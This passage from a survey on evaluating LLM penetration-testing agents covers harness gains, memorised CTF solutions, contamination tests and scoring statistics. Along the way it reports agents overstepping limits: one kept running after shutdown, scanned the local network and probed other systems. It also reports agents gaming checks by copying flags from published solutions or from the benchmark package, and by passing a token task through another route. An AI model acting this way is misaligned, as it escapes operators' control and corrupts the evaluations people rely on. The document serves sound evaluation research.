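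### Gains that carried over to held-out tasks

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) removed 10 faulty tasks from InterCode-CTF and divided the other 90 into 54 development tasks and 36 held-out test tasks of similar difficulty. Their agent ran on a Qwen2.5 coding model with 32 billion parameters.

In the experiment closest to ordinary harness tuning, the same model repeatedly redesigned the agent's workflow (its sequence of planning, model calls and tool use) based on how earlier designs scored on the development tasks. The original agent failed an average of 16.2 of the 36 test tasks, compared with 13.2 after two rounds of redesign and 13.4 after nine. The improvement therefore carried over to tasks outside the tuning set, but the last seven rounds added nothing there. The size of the improvement is a little uncertain because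 another table in the paper gives the original agent's average as 15.1 failures, which would make the gain about two tasks instead of three.

The types of failure suggest why the gain transferred. Before the redesign, the agent failed an average of 2.9 test tasks because the harness couldn't parse its output. After the redesign, it failed none for that reason, but the average number it failed because it ran out of rounds rose from 7.3 to 9.4. Parseable output helps on any challenge, so this part of the gain should carry over to other benchmarks in the same harness. This part of the gain is little evidence of whether the agent became better at attacking.

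Wei and colleagues ran the redesigned workflows only on InterCode-CTF. On NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, they tested only repeated attempts and longer ones. Raising the limit from 10 rounds to 30 increased the average number of solved tasks from 17.3 to 20.9 of 36 on the InterCode-CTF test set, from 5.1 to 6.8 of 200 on NYU CTF Bench, and from 2.0 to 2.5 of 40 on Cybench. The gain was 10 percentage points on the first benchmark and about 1 point on each of the others. But the relative gains on the harder benchmarks were at least as large (33% and 25%, compared with 21%), so the point gains there may be small only because this model could solve very few of the tasks.

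The paper's best-known result, an improvement of more than 40% for under $36 of computing, comes from letting the agent retry the test tasks themselves with a prompt rewritten after each failure, so it is not evidence of transfer. After ten attempts per task, 6.7 tasks remained unsolved, compared with 7.0 when the agent retried with the original prompt. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts helped, because the text reports better results on the test tasks but a table lists 16.2 failures before training and 16.8 or 16.6 after it.

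Retrying works only when failed attempts have no consequences. Wei and colleagues point out that some targets lock an account after several failed logins, so an attacker has to improve the agent elsewhere and then succeed on the first attempt. The improvements help only if they transfer to the real target.

### What a specialised harness adds to a plain coding agent

A new harness that beats an old one often uses a newer model too. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary tried to separate the two effects in *Baselines Before Architecture* (July 2026). They ran general coding agents with no security features on the XBOW benchmark, a public set of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. They compared the results with published scores for specialised systems that used the same or nearly the same model.

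The plain agent was Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding tool. It made two full passes through the benchmark with each model.

| Model | Plain Codex, average of two passes | Specialised system | Difference | Codex, solved in either pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | MAPTA: 76.9% | 9.6 points | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | PentestGPT V2: 85.0% | 5.2 points | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | None | n/a | 95.2% |

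MAPTA divides the work between a coordinator, agents that carry out the attack and a validator that checks it. PentestGPT V2 adds a memory, a set of 38 tools and a search through possible lines of attack. Both solved more tasks than plain Codex did in one pass, but a newer model made a much larger difference. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 in the same harness added 25 points. Some of that gain could come from GPT-5.5's higher spending limit, though it solved 89 of the 104 tasks within GPT-5's limit. Newer models may also have been trained on more discussion of these public challenges.

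The last column shows how much a second attempt helps, and it isn't evidence that the plain agent is better. Dhakal and colleagues exclude it from their estimate of what the harness adds.

Their repeated passes can also be used to estimate how much a single score varies by chance. With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 tasks in each pass but only 59 in both, so 22 tasks changed result between identical runs. If Codex solves a task with probability p, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one run. The variance of the total score is therefore about 11, and its standard deviation is √11 ≈ 3.3 tasks, or 3.2 points. The best of 20 identical copies of Codex would beat the average copy by about 6 points.

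That is slightly more than PentestGPT V2's lead. Selection alone could produce a lead of this size, though this doesn't show that its developers picked a lucky version. The lead may also be smaller than it looks, because no whole number of tasks out of 104 gives exactly 85.0%. If the real count was 88, the lead is 4.8 points, and the scale that Dhakal and colleagues propose treats systems within 5 points of each other as practically comparable. MAPTA's 9.6-point lead is harder to attribute to luck. MAPTA was also cheaper, at about 21 cents per challenge compared with 27 for Codex.

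Neither comparison is a controlled experiment. Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun the specialised systems, the spending limits differed, and about 40 of the targets needed repairs before they would run. The plain baseline, Codex with its default prompt, was also selected as the best of three coding agents and three prompts, all compared on the same 104 tasks. Codex led the other two agents by an average of 14 to 18 tasks, so luck can't explain much of its lead.

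Both rejected prompts contained security instructions that a specialist might expect to help. The agent solved 64 and then 58 tasks with one, and 60 and then 68 with the other, compared with 70 both times with the default prompt. The second prompt's shortfall could partly be chance, but there is no sign that expert advice in the prompt improves an agent that already has a good general prompt.

### Thirty challenges without published solutions

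Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues built three specialised agent designs of increasing complexity and compared them with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 30 of the XBOW challenges (*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, May 2026). XBOW has released no official solutions to these challenges. The researchers solved all 30 by hand to see where the agents went wrong.

In the simplest design, a single "executor" does everything. The next design adds an evaluator that can send an action back before the executor carries it out. The most complex one also has a planner, which explores the application and writes a plan for the other two to follow.

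| Agent | Model | Successful runs | Solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | GPT-5 | 45 of 90 (50%) | 19 | 12 | $0.90 |
| Executor and evaluator | GPT-5 | 50 of 90 (56%) | 19 | 14 | $0.64 |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | GPT-5 | 53 of 90 (59%) | 19 | 16 | $0.59 |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.5 | 19 of 30 (63%) | 19 | One run only | $1.26 |

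Claude Code solved 19 challenges with one attempt at each. Bouchari and colleagues' own designs also solved 19, with three attempts at each. The paper describes their performance as comparable because the totals match, but per attempt, Claude Code was slightly ahead of the best specialised design. Claude Code also used a different model, so the comparison doesn't show which harness is better.

The comparison among the three designs is cleaner because all of them used GPT-5. Added structure didn't widen the range of challenges the agent could solve, but it made success more reliable and cheaper. The planner design succeeded in eight more runs than the executor alone. Judging by how often repeated runs disagreed, chance would usually produce a difference of only about three. The choice of model mattered more than the added structure here too. The executor solved 19 challenges at least once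 with GPT-5, but only 9 with the older GPT-4.1.

The lack of solutions makes memorised answers less likely, though unofficial write-ups may exist. It does not prevent developers from fitting the harness to the tasks. Bouchari and colleagues describe no separate set of challenges for development, so the planner's advantage might be smaller on 30 other challenges.

They also conclude that all the agents hit a common ceiling because of "fundamental limitations in how LLMs reason about security". Later results make that doubtful. Every agent in their study failed the three cross-site scripting challenges, in which an attacker gets a web page to run hostile code, and they blame the lack of a browser. Two months later, Dhakal and colleagues reported that plain Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded in 44 of 46 attempts (95.7%) at the 23 XBOW challenges in this category. If those 23 include the same three,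 Codex solved at least two of them. A designer who had added special machinery to the harness in May to fix these failures would have been fitting the agent to the weaknesses of one generation of models.

### Settings chosen on fifty challenges

Developers also tune the settings that control how a model writes. Temperature sets how randomly it chooses words, top-p restricts the choice to the more probable ones, and a token limit caps the length of each response. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2025) varied all three in D-CIPHER, a harness with a planner and several executors, and reported which values worked best.

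The tests used CTFTiny, a set of 50 challenges picked from NYU CTF Bench to be neither too easy nor too hard. Difficulty was measured by how many of 12 earlier agent configurations had solved each challenge. Some of those configurations were versions of D-CIPHER, so the agent's own results helped determine the benchmark later used to tune it.

With Claude 4 Sonnet, the best temperature was 1.0, the best top-p was 1.0 and the best token limit was 4,096, each with 38 challenges solved. These values are also D-CIPHER's defaults, and Shao and colleagues appear to have changed one setting at a time, so all three results probably come from the same baseline run. If that run was lucky, all three recommendations lose their support.

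The default settings could have come first by luck. There were 15 combinations of settings, and across most values of top-p the agent solved 32 to 34 challenges. If every combination were equally good and averaged 33, the highest score should be about 37 to 39 by chance. However, D-CIPHER's developers had fixed the default in advance, and it would have had only a one in 15 chance of coming first if all the combinations were equally good. The default may therefore have a real advantage, perhaps because the developers wrote the prompts while using those settings.

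GPT-4.1 did best at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, but it solved only one more challenge than at the default settings (21 versus 20). That difference is small enough to dismiss, but its drop from 20 to 10 when the token limit doubled is not.

Shao and colleagues don't report testing the chosen settings on fresh tasks, but they say the settings aren't universally optimal and offer them as a starting point. NYU CTF Bench had 150 challenges left over for such a test, although many would have been too hard to show a difference between settings.

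### How to tell general method from a good fit

Designers of specialised harnesses can reasonably argue that a harness may score higher because it enforces habits that help in attacking any system. Human testers also explore before attacking, record what has failed, and verify a result before reporting it. The results above offer some support for this argument. The redesigned workflow helped on held-out tasks, and the planner reduced wasted effort, a benefit that seems unlikely to depend on the details of 30 web applications.

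To test the reply, researchers would freeze the harness and a plain agent, give both the same model and budget, and run them on tasks that neither developer had used. The useful measure is the harness's lead,

L = S(harness) − S(plain agent),

on the old tasks and on the new ones. Suppose the harness leads by 77% to 67% on the old benchmark. If the scores on a harder set are 40% and 30%, the harness has lost 37 points but kept its whole lead, which suggests that its method is general. If both agents score 30%, the lead came from the old benchmark, whether through fitting or through luck. The new tasks need to be of middling difficulty, because the lead will vanish anyway if both agents solve everything or nothing.

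A lead would be stronger evidence still if it held on tasks from several sources and with a model released after the harness was finished. None of the studies above reports such a result. The tasks could come from live competitions, like those Lee and colleagues used, or from rewritten versions of old challenges. A real network would be a more demanding test of method because it requires more than finding flags. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) ran their own harness, ARTEMIS, alongside six existing agents and ten human professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Such a comparison can isolate the value of a harness only where the agents share a model.

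## How can memorised solutions be told apart from transferable skill?

Comparing two harnesses that run the same model largely cancels out the effect of what the model has memorised, because both can draw on it, but it doesn't show how much of either score comes from memory. A language model may remember a challenge's flag, in which case it needs no skill. It may remember the steps of a published solution, which will work on that target but may not work on the next. Or it may know a general technique and work out how to apply it, which is the skill that transfers. A benchmark that checks only the flag counts all three as successes.

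### A teaching application with published answers

Juice Shop is a deliberately insecure online shop for teaching web security. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a free online companion guide with step-by-step solutions to every challenge. A model's training data may well contain the guide or one of the many articles based on it.

Researchers still use Juice Shop to show what agents can do. *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing* (2025) reports an 82.0% success rate over 12 runs as evidence of "practical security testing capability". No whole number of successes out of 12 gives 82%, so the figure probably averages partial scores. The system also logs an input as a successful probe when it matches a known attack pattern. If those probes count towards the 82%, an agent could earn points by sending familiar attack strings that had no effect.

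In a larger test, McGrath (2026, *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*) ran six freely available models 100 times each on eight Juice Shop tasks. Their pass rates ranged from 85.4% to 98.5%. These scores are hard to interpret because all six models could already describe Juice Shop and its weaknesses when McGrath asked them about it.

In McGrath's test, Devstral Small 2 made 77% of its successful attacks with its first request. A model that had memorised the answers would do this, but so might a model that had learned a few famous attacks and met an easy target. Testing the model on an application with the same weaknesses but a new name, new pages and no published guide could separate the two explanations, but McGrath's test has no such comparison.

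Memory seems to help most when one remembered step is nearly the whole solution. McGrath also tried three tasks that required extracting data from the shop's database over many steps, but removed them after Qwen3.5 27B failed all 256 attempts. The same model passed 97.5% of its attempts at the eight remaining tasks. McGrath thinks the harness contributed to the failures on the removed tasks because it kept no organised record of earlier steps.

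The models passed some tasks without carrying out the intended attack. In one task, they were supposed to crack the secret that protects a login token, but Juice Shop has no such secret. The models instead logged in as the administrator by another route and used the valid token they received. They passed 98.5% of the time because the harness checked only whether the response contained the administrator's email address.

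### Twenty-four versions of one challenge

Honarvar and colleagues tested whether models depend on the surface details of challenges that may have been in their training data. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, rewrites a challenge's Python code without changing what it does, so the same attack still recovers the flag. The tool then runs a known solution to confirm that the new version is solvable.

Evolve-CTF can change the code in three ways:

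- **Renaming** replaces the names of variables, functions and classes with unrelated words or random strings.
- **Inserted code** adds loops, conditionals (if-then statements) or functions that have no effect, or misleading comments. A combined version adds some of all four, with a similar total amount of extra code.
- **Obfuscation** uses a separate program, PyObfuscator, to rename everything, encrypt the text and compress the result, so that the file no longer reads like a program.

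A version can have no inserted code, one of the four kinds or all four, which makes six options. Each option comes with or without renaming and with or without obfuscation, giving 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions, including the original.

Honarvar and colleagues used 14 challenges from InterCode and 2 from Cybench. They tested nine leading models from late 2025 and also ran four of them with extra reasoning, making 13 configurations. They ran each configuration five times on every version of each challenge, for 24,960 attempts in total, or 1,040 for each type of version. Each attempt allowed up to 200,000 tokens (fragments of text) and three flag submissions.

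| Change to the code | Original names | Renamed | Points lost to renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% | 0.7 |
| Comments | 97.0% | 96.1% | 0.9 |
| Conditionals | 95.1% | 91.0% | 4.1 |
| Functions | 94.3% | 89.4% | 4.9 |
| Loops | 88.5% | 81.2% | 7.3 |
| All four kinds | 64.0% | 55.7% | 8.3 |
| Obfuscation only | 28.4% | 27.1% | 1.3 |

Adding inserted code before obfuscation made little further difference, with scores between 22.9% and 28.8%.

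Of the 16 challenges behind these scores, three can be solved by running the supplied script without understanding it. The models solved those three almost every time, however heavily Evolve-CTF had changed the code, so these challenges add nearly 19 percentage points to every score. Without them, the original score would still be about 97%, but the score with all four kinds of inserted code would fall from 64% to about 56%, and the score with obfuscation alone from 28% to about 12%.

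### What a fall in the score can show

Renaming, the CTF equivalent of renumbering a network, lowered the models' scores by only 0.7 points. This small drop is good evidence that they did not depend on familiar names to solve the original challenges.

Renaming lowered the score more when the code was cluttered, by 7.3 points after Evolve-CTF had inserted loops and by 8.3 points after it had inserted all four kinds of addition. The uncertainty ranges for these comparisons touch or overlap, but renaming lowered the score in every row of the table. The drop is probably larger in cluttered code because meaningful names help a model find the original code among the additions. Human programmers use names in the same way, so the larger drop isn't evidence of a memorised solution.

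The models could still have recognised a challenge from its code structure, which renaming leaves intact, or from its task description, which still fits the rewritten program. They could then have recalled the published method.

The much lower scores under obfuscation are slight evidence against memorisation. The flag should be the same in all 24 versions, because the program still does the same thing. A model that associated the flag with the task description could therefore submit it however scrambled the code was. On the 13 challenges that require some understanding of the code, the models succeeded only about 12% of the time, so few of them can have done this. Some may have memorised a flag but not submitted it because they couldn't confirm it, but they had three guesses, and a wrong one would have done little harm.

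The fall may show only that the task became harder. Across the whole experiment, 97.9% of failures came from running out of tokens and 1.1% from submitting three wrong flags. The models made 4,440 tool calls on the original challenges and 8,776 on the versions with all four kinds of inserted code. With obfuscation, the model must also recover readable code first. In one failed attempt that Honarvar and colleagues examined, a syntax error in the model's decompression script led it to waste much of its budget before it got the script right.

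The choice of challenges also limits the conclusions. Honarvar and colleagues picked challenges that four earlier models could already solve reliably, since making an unsolvable challenge harder would reveal nothing. But if published solutions had helped those models, this selection would favour contaminated challenges. It also favours short, easy programs, which a model can solve without meaningful names. Renaming might reduce success rates more on challenges that a model can only just solve.

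A comparison with newly written challenges would help to separate difficulty from memory. Let P be the score on public challenges and N the score on new ones that the models solve equally often in their original form. If both sets go through the same changes, the part of the fall that might come from memory is

M = [P(original) − P(changed)] − [N(original) − N(changed)].

Inserting all four kinds of code lowered the score on the public challenges from 98% to 64%. Honarvar and colleagues did not test new challenges, but if the same insertions had lowered the score on those from 98% to 68%, M would be 34 − 30 = 4 points. Most of the fall on the public challenges would then reflect the extra difficulty.

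### How agents obtained 1,056 flags

Researchers can also look for memorised answers in the record of what an agent did. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, published in August 2026, does this for 240 challenges from four benchmarks: InterCode, Cybench, CTFTiny and a collection from the practice platform Hack The Box. In the D-CIPHER harness, six leading models made 1,435 attempts, 1,388 of them usable, and recovered 1,056 flags.

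Two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each labelled the steps of every attempt and identified the first one that exploited the target. The judges came from different model families to reduce bias towards any one model, though Claude Opus 4.8 was also one of the six models being tested. A fixed rule then compared this step with the point where the flag first appeared. If the flag came from the target after a real attack, the rule counted the attack as executed. Human experts decided the 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning.

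The table uses the Claude judge's judgements, as the researchers did for their main results. Some counts were calculated from their published percentages and totals.

| How the agent obtained the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executed an attack on the target | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derived it by reasoning that experts verified | 115 | 10.9% |
| Found it exposed, with no attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled it from training | 9 | 0.9% |
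| Looked it up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Guessed it, found it leaked in the run's context, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last four categories, which the researchers call unsupported, make up 16.2% of the flags. In one InterCode attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to analyse. It wrote that the challenge was "well-known" and produced the correct flag anyway. In a Cybench attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target, so it found the competition organisers' public solution and copied the flag.

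Exposed flags were about nine times as common as recalled and looked-up flags combined. An agent that finds an exposed flag may have shown no attacking skill, but it hasn't relied on memory either. Repairing the challenge fixes an exposed flag, while a recalled flag requires a new challenge. Repair won't always be simple, because only five challenges exposed their flags to all six models. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40.3% were solved by a mixture of executed attacks and other routes.

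Counting only executed attacks would lower the overall success rate from 76% to 55% of usable attempts. It would also reorder the models, with a correlation of only 0.60 between the old and new rankings. The size of the correction depends much more on the benchmark than on the model. Unsupported flags made up 8.6% of those recovered on CTFTiny and 31.0% on Cybench.

These figures can't measure all the help the models got from memory, so the 17 recalled or looked-up flags are a minimum. The method can catch a remembered answer, but if an agent remembers a published solution and carries out its steps, the judges will correctly record an executed attack, just as they would if the agent had worked out the steps itself.

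The judges appear reliable enough for the main result. Security researchers re-examined 92 flags without knowing the verdicts, and agreed with 93.5% of the executed attacks and 86.7% of the exposed flags. Those percentages fit 72 of 77 and 13 of 15. If the experts were right wherever they disagreed, and the same error rates hold for the rest, the number of executed attacks would be

770 × 72/77 + 151 × 2/15 ≈ 740,

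or 70% of all flags instead of 73%. The figure for exposed flags is less certain because the experts checked so few. The judges' labels also averaged 98.3 out of 100 in an automated audit, but this is weaker evidence, since the auditor seems to have come from the same model family as the judge it was checking.

The researchers also tried a much simpler check, based on keywords in the command that produced each flag, but it barely distinguished unsupported flags from executed attacks. It marked 29.0% of the unsupported cases as unsupported, but also 28.2% of the executed attacks. The same command can be careful analysis in one challenge and a lucky discovery in another, so a judge needs to see what came before it.

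### Targets newer than the training data

A model can't have memorised the solution to a target that did not exist when its developers collected its training data. If it does much worse on targets that appeared after then, memorisation may have inflated its score on the older ones.

Testing on targets newer than a model's training data guards against memorised solutions only until developers release newer models. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes penetration tests on machines released after 2021, when the training data of the OpenAI models used at the time ended. Later models may well have trained on solutions to the same machines. The testers also asked each model whether it knew the target. A yes is evidence of prior exposure, as it was for Juice Shop, but a no proves little because a model may fail to connect a machine's name with a solution it could still reproduce.

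*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' results on real vulnerabilities from before and after the models' training cutoff. The agents tried to trigger 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, on unpatched systems. They used two OpenAI models with a cutoff of September 2024. GPT-5.1 Codex Max succeeded on 58.6% of the older flaws and 52.4% of the newer ones, while GPT-5.1 Codex, on a lower reasoning setting, succeeded on 48.3% and 45.2%.

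Neither drop is large, but the test could easily have missed a substantial effect. The percentages imply 58 older flaws and 42 newer ones. With success rates near 50%, the difference between the groups has a standard error of

√(0.25/58 + 0.25/42) ≈ 0.10,

or 10 points. The results are compatible with no drop at all or with one of more than 20 points. Pu and colleagues also gave the agents the patch that fixed each flaw, which shows roughly where the flaw is. Memory would probably help more in a test where the agent had to find the weakness itself.

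A larger collection, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), also shows little sign of contamination. It gives agents the code and a written description for each of 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The paper added 139 recent cases, partly to check for contamination, and found no strong effect. The best agents at the time solved about 20% of the tasks. At that rate, a score on 139 cases has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, so a five-point difference could go unnoticed.

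Comparing an agent's scores on targets from before and after its model's training cutoff can also mislead in other ways. Newer targets may be easier or harder than older ones, which can create a difference in scores or hide one caused by memorisation. Developers may train a model on material published after its stated cutoff. An agent with web access can look up recent solutions whatever its model's cutoff. A new vulnerability may belong to a familiar family, so a good score on recent targets doesn't show that an agent can handle a new kind of weakness.

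### Targets with no published solution

Keeping the challenge itself secret offers stronger protection against memorisation. The 30 web challenges described earlier have no official solutions, but they are public. Challenges in a live competition are new to everyone when the competition starts.

Lee and colleagues compared their agents' results in five live competitions in 2025 with those on the older challenges in NYU CTF Bench. They ran GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now old models, in two harnesses each, with three attempts at each challenge. On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the benchmark challenges and 6.3% of the live ones.

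Contamination could explain the difference, but so could difficulty, and Lee and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate the two. They judged difficulty from the weights that CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, assigns to each event. The weights were broadly similar, but an event's weight is a poor guide to the difficulty of its individual challenges. The percentages imply 176 live challenges, of which the best pairing of model and harness solved 17 and the others between 9 and 12. With so few successes, a handful of easier challenges would have narrowed the gap considerably.

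Lee and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of memorisation by telling the D-CIPHER agent not to use any prior knowledge of the challenge. The number of solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, which they take as a sign that the agent had relied on remembered solutions. However, the instruction was to avoid "any pre-trained knowledge", which could also have discouraged the agent from using ordinary security knowledge. Giving the same instruction on live challenges, where the agent has no solutions to remember, would help to separate the two explanations. If scores fell just as much there, the instruction itself would be the cause.

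With a web search tool, D-CIPHER's score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, or 62 more successes in 540. The logs contained 63 cases in which the agent copied a flag from an outside source and 8 in which it used a published solution, so copying could account for the whole improvement. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it.

An agent can solve a secret challenge from memory if the designer reused an old puzzle with a new flag, because the remembered procedure still works. Challenges are also hard to keep secret. Contestants publish solutions once a competition ends, and a company that runs a commercial model may keep the challenges that testers send to it. Keeping a challenge private also prevents outside researchers from checking it for faults such as an exposed flag.

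## How should a test on unseen targets be designed and scored?

A test on new targets can mislead even though the agent can't have memorised their solutions. The developer may have tried thirty versions of the agent on them and reported only the best. Each target may contain a weakness the agent already knows alongside the new one. Or there may be so few targets that one more could change the conclusion. To avoid most of these faults, testers have to make several decisions before the agent runs.

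### Decisions to make before the test

Testers should first state which kind of change the agent should handle, because new addresses, new instances of a known weakness and new vulnerability families each require different targets. Lukáš and colleagues changed only the addresses, and one of their stated hypotheses was that practice on the new network would reduce the loss in performance. Reptile practised on that network, the sixth, and still won only 2.8% of the time. Because they had stated the hypothesis, this result clearly counts against it.

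How the targets should be divided depends on the stated change between training and testing. Suppose a developer records 1,000 attempts on ten machines and sets aside 200 attempts at random for testing. All ten machines will almost certainly appear in both groups, so the test measures performance on seen targets. Testing on a new vulnerability family requires keeping every machine from that family out of training, and testing on a new application requires keeping out every version of that application.

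*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* divided the targets for PrivEsc-LLM, the Linux privilege-escalation agent, at several levels. In one family, the training systems used 24 different programs, the held-out systems used three others, and the final benchmark used programs from neither group. The Docker family appeared only in the benchmark.

A machine with several weaknesses can undermine this kind of split, because the agent can ignore the unfamiliar weakness and get in through a familiar one. Happe and Cito (2025) describe a similar problem in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*. They first tested language models on a practice machine that offered several routes to full control, and the models always took the same easy ones. Happe and Cito later switched to a separate machine for each class of weakness.

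After fixing the split, the developer should search the training data for passwords, file names and other details from the test. PrivEsc-LLM's developers scanned every training record for such details and rejected any record that contained one. They also scanned for phrases referring to the solutions they had given the teacher model. A later audit found no matches of either kind. A search like this finds only literal copies, and it can't cover the data used to train someone else's base model.

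Happe and Cito recommend two precautions against that second problem. The test system can generate new names, passwords and file paths each time it starts, so a remembered value no longer works. Its files and documentation can contain canaries, unique strings that make it easier to detect later whether a model's training data included the test.

The developer also needs a separate set of targets for choosing between versions of the agent, since picking the best of many versions inflates its score on the targets used to pick it. If the final test uses a new vulnerability family, this selection set should contain a different new family. With ten families, for example, a developer could train on eight, choose the agent on the ninth and test it once on the tenth. PrivEsc-LLM's selection targets all came from families used in training.

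### Running the agent

During the test, the agent should either be frozen or be allowed a stated amount of learning, such as the 150 practice episodes that Lukáš and colleagues gave MAML. This applies to the harness too, because if it saves notes from one run and supplies them in the next, the agent is learning between runs even though the model's parameters stay fixed. The ReAct agent in the renumbering study was shown its last ten actions but carried nothing over to the next episode.

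After the main test, the developer runs the same-target check from the earlier invented example, using a separate copy of the agent trained on the test family. This order avoids the temptation to adjust the main agent based on the check's result.

Baselines help show how hard the targets are. An agent that acts at random provides a floor, and comparison with the unmodified model shows how much the training or harness added. On the PrivEsc-LLM benchmark, earlier work found that conventional tools solved 8% to 25% of the scenarios and that one professional tester with seven years' experience solved about 75%. Normann and colleagues treat these results only as reference points because the tester worked with different tools and took about five minutes per scenario. They also tested the teacher model used in the final training recipe, and it succeeded in 99.2% of its runs.

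A badly configured baseline can make an agent look better than it is. Happe and Cito give the example of ZAP, a web application scanner. One of its automatic modes stops after a minute by default, which is too short for a thorough scan. Testers should therefore publish a tool's settings along with its score.

The agent needs several runs on each target, each with the same budget and a fresh copy of the target. The test system must also reliably stop the agent when a run ends. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one run, shutting down the target did not stop the agent. It kept working on the researchers' computer, scanned the local network and began probing other systems before the researchers noticed and stopped it.

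### Success within a fixed number of rounds

A success rate means little without a budget, because an agent with more time will usually succeed more often. Let H be the round in which a run first succeeds, with H = ∞ if it never does. The success rate within r rounds is

P(H ≤ r),

which testers estimate by dividing the number of runs that succeeded by round r by the total number of runs. If every run continues to round 60, one experiment gives the success rate for every smaller budget as well.

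The choice of r can greatly change a comparison. Within 20 rounds, PrivEsc-LLM succeeded in 93.3% of its runs and DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger general model, in 52.5%. Within 60 rounds, DeepSeek V3.2 reached 92.5%, while PrivEsc-LLM gained one more success and reached 94.2%. The lead shrank from 41 percentage points to less than 2. Reporting both results shows that the trained agent needed fewer rounds and that the general model succeeded almost as often when given more.

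Rounds are an imperfect unit because an agent can issue several commands in one round. Testers can also report time, cost or the number of commands, which makes it harder for an agent to look efficient just by issuing more commands per round.

A best-of-k score answers a different question, which is whether the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

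1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A best-of-ten score would hide PrivEsc-LLM's one clear weakness, the Docker scenario, which it solved in two of ten runs. PrivEsc-LLM would score 12 out of 12 scenarios, the same as Claude Opus 4.7. An agent with a true success rate of 20% would solve a scenario at least once in ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. Ten attempts of 20 rounds also use up to 200 rounds, so the result isn't comparable with a single 20-round attempt.

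Best-of-k scores can also distinguish between agents with the same average score. In the invented example below, one agent always solves the same half of the targets and never solves the rest, while the other has a 50% chance of solving each target.

| Agent | Average single-run success | Solved at least once in five runs | Solved in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half of the targets | 50% | 50% | 50% |
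| Has an even chance on every target | 50% | 97% | 3% |

The first agent is more likely to be locked in, because its success depends entirely on the target, while the second is unreliable on every target. If testers publish the number of successes on each target, readers can tell the two apart and calculate any of these scores themselves.

### How certain is 93.3%?

PrivEsc-LLM's 93.3% represents 112 successes in 120 runs. To express the uncertainty in such a figure, Normann and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest methods when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. For a success rate p over n independent trials, the interval is

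[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Putting in p = 112/120 and n = 120 gives a range from 87.4% to 96.6%.

The 120 runs were ten runs on each of 12 scenarios, so they weren't independent trials, as that range requires. The agent succeeded in every run on 11 scenarios and in two of ten on the other, so the scenario nearly determines a run's result. If we count scenarios instead of runs, with 11 of 12 solved reliably, the same formula gives a range from 64.6% to 98.5%.

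The wider range is a better estimate of how the agent would do on other scenarios of the same general kind. It is still rough, because it counts the Docker scenario as a complete failure and treats the 12 scenarios as a random sample. The scenarios were not chosen at random, although two professional testers judged them representative.

Another method keeps all the runs but allows for the similarity between runs on the same scenario. The survey statistician Kish measured the effect of such grouping with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark from outside security, applies to tests of language models:

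design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how similar runs on the same scenario are. It ranges from 0, if they are no more alike than runs on different scenarios, to 1, if they always agree. For PrivEsc-LLM, ρ is about 0.78, so the design effect is 1 + 0.78 × 9 ≈ 8. The 120 runs therefore contain about as much information about new scenarios as 15 independent runs.

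The standard error rises accordingly, from 2.3 points to 6.7. But an ordinary 95% interval based on the larger error would extend above 100%, which shows that the method is unreliable here. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for this kind of correction, and the benchmark has only 12 scenarios.

### Why repeated runs do not replace more targets

More runs give a more precise success rate on the targets in the test, but they can't show how the agent would do on targets that aren't there. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this precise by treating the items in a test as a random sample from a larger population. If n targets each get K runs, the variance of the average score is

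(B + W/K) / n,

where B is the variance between targets in the agent's true success rate, and W is the average variance between runs on the same target. Increasing K shrinks only the second term, while increasing n shrinks both.

In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which gives B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. The table uses these values for different ways of allocating 120 runs, with one unlimited case for comparison.

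| Targets | Runs per target | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 9.1 points |
| 24 | 5 | 7.0 points |
| 40 | 3 | 5.9 points |
| 120 | 1 | 4.6 points |
| 12 | Unlimited | 8.3 points |

With 12 targets, increasing the runs per target from ten to an unlimited number lowers the standard error of the solve rate by less than one percentage point. Spreading the same 120 runs over 120 targets halves the standard error. Some repetition is still useful, because a single run per target can't distinguish an agent that always solves the same half of the targets from one that has a 50% chance of solving each target.

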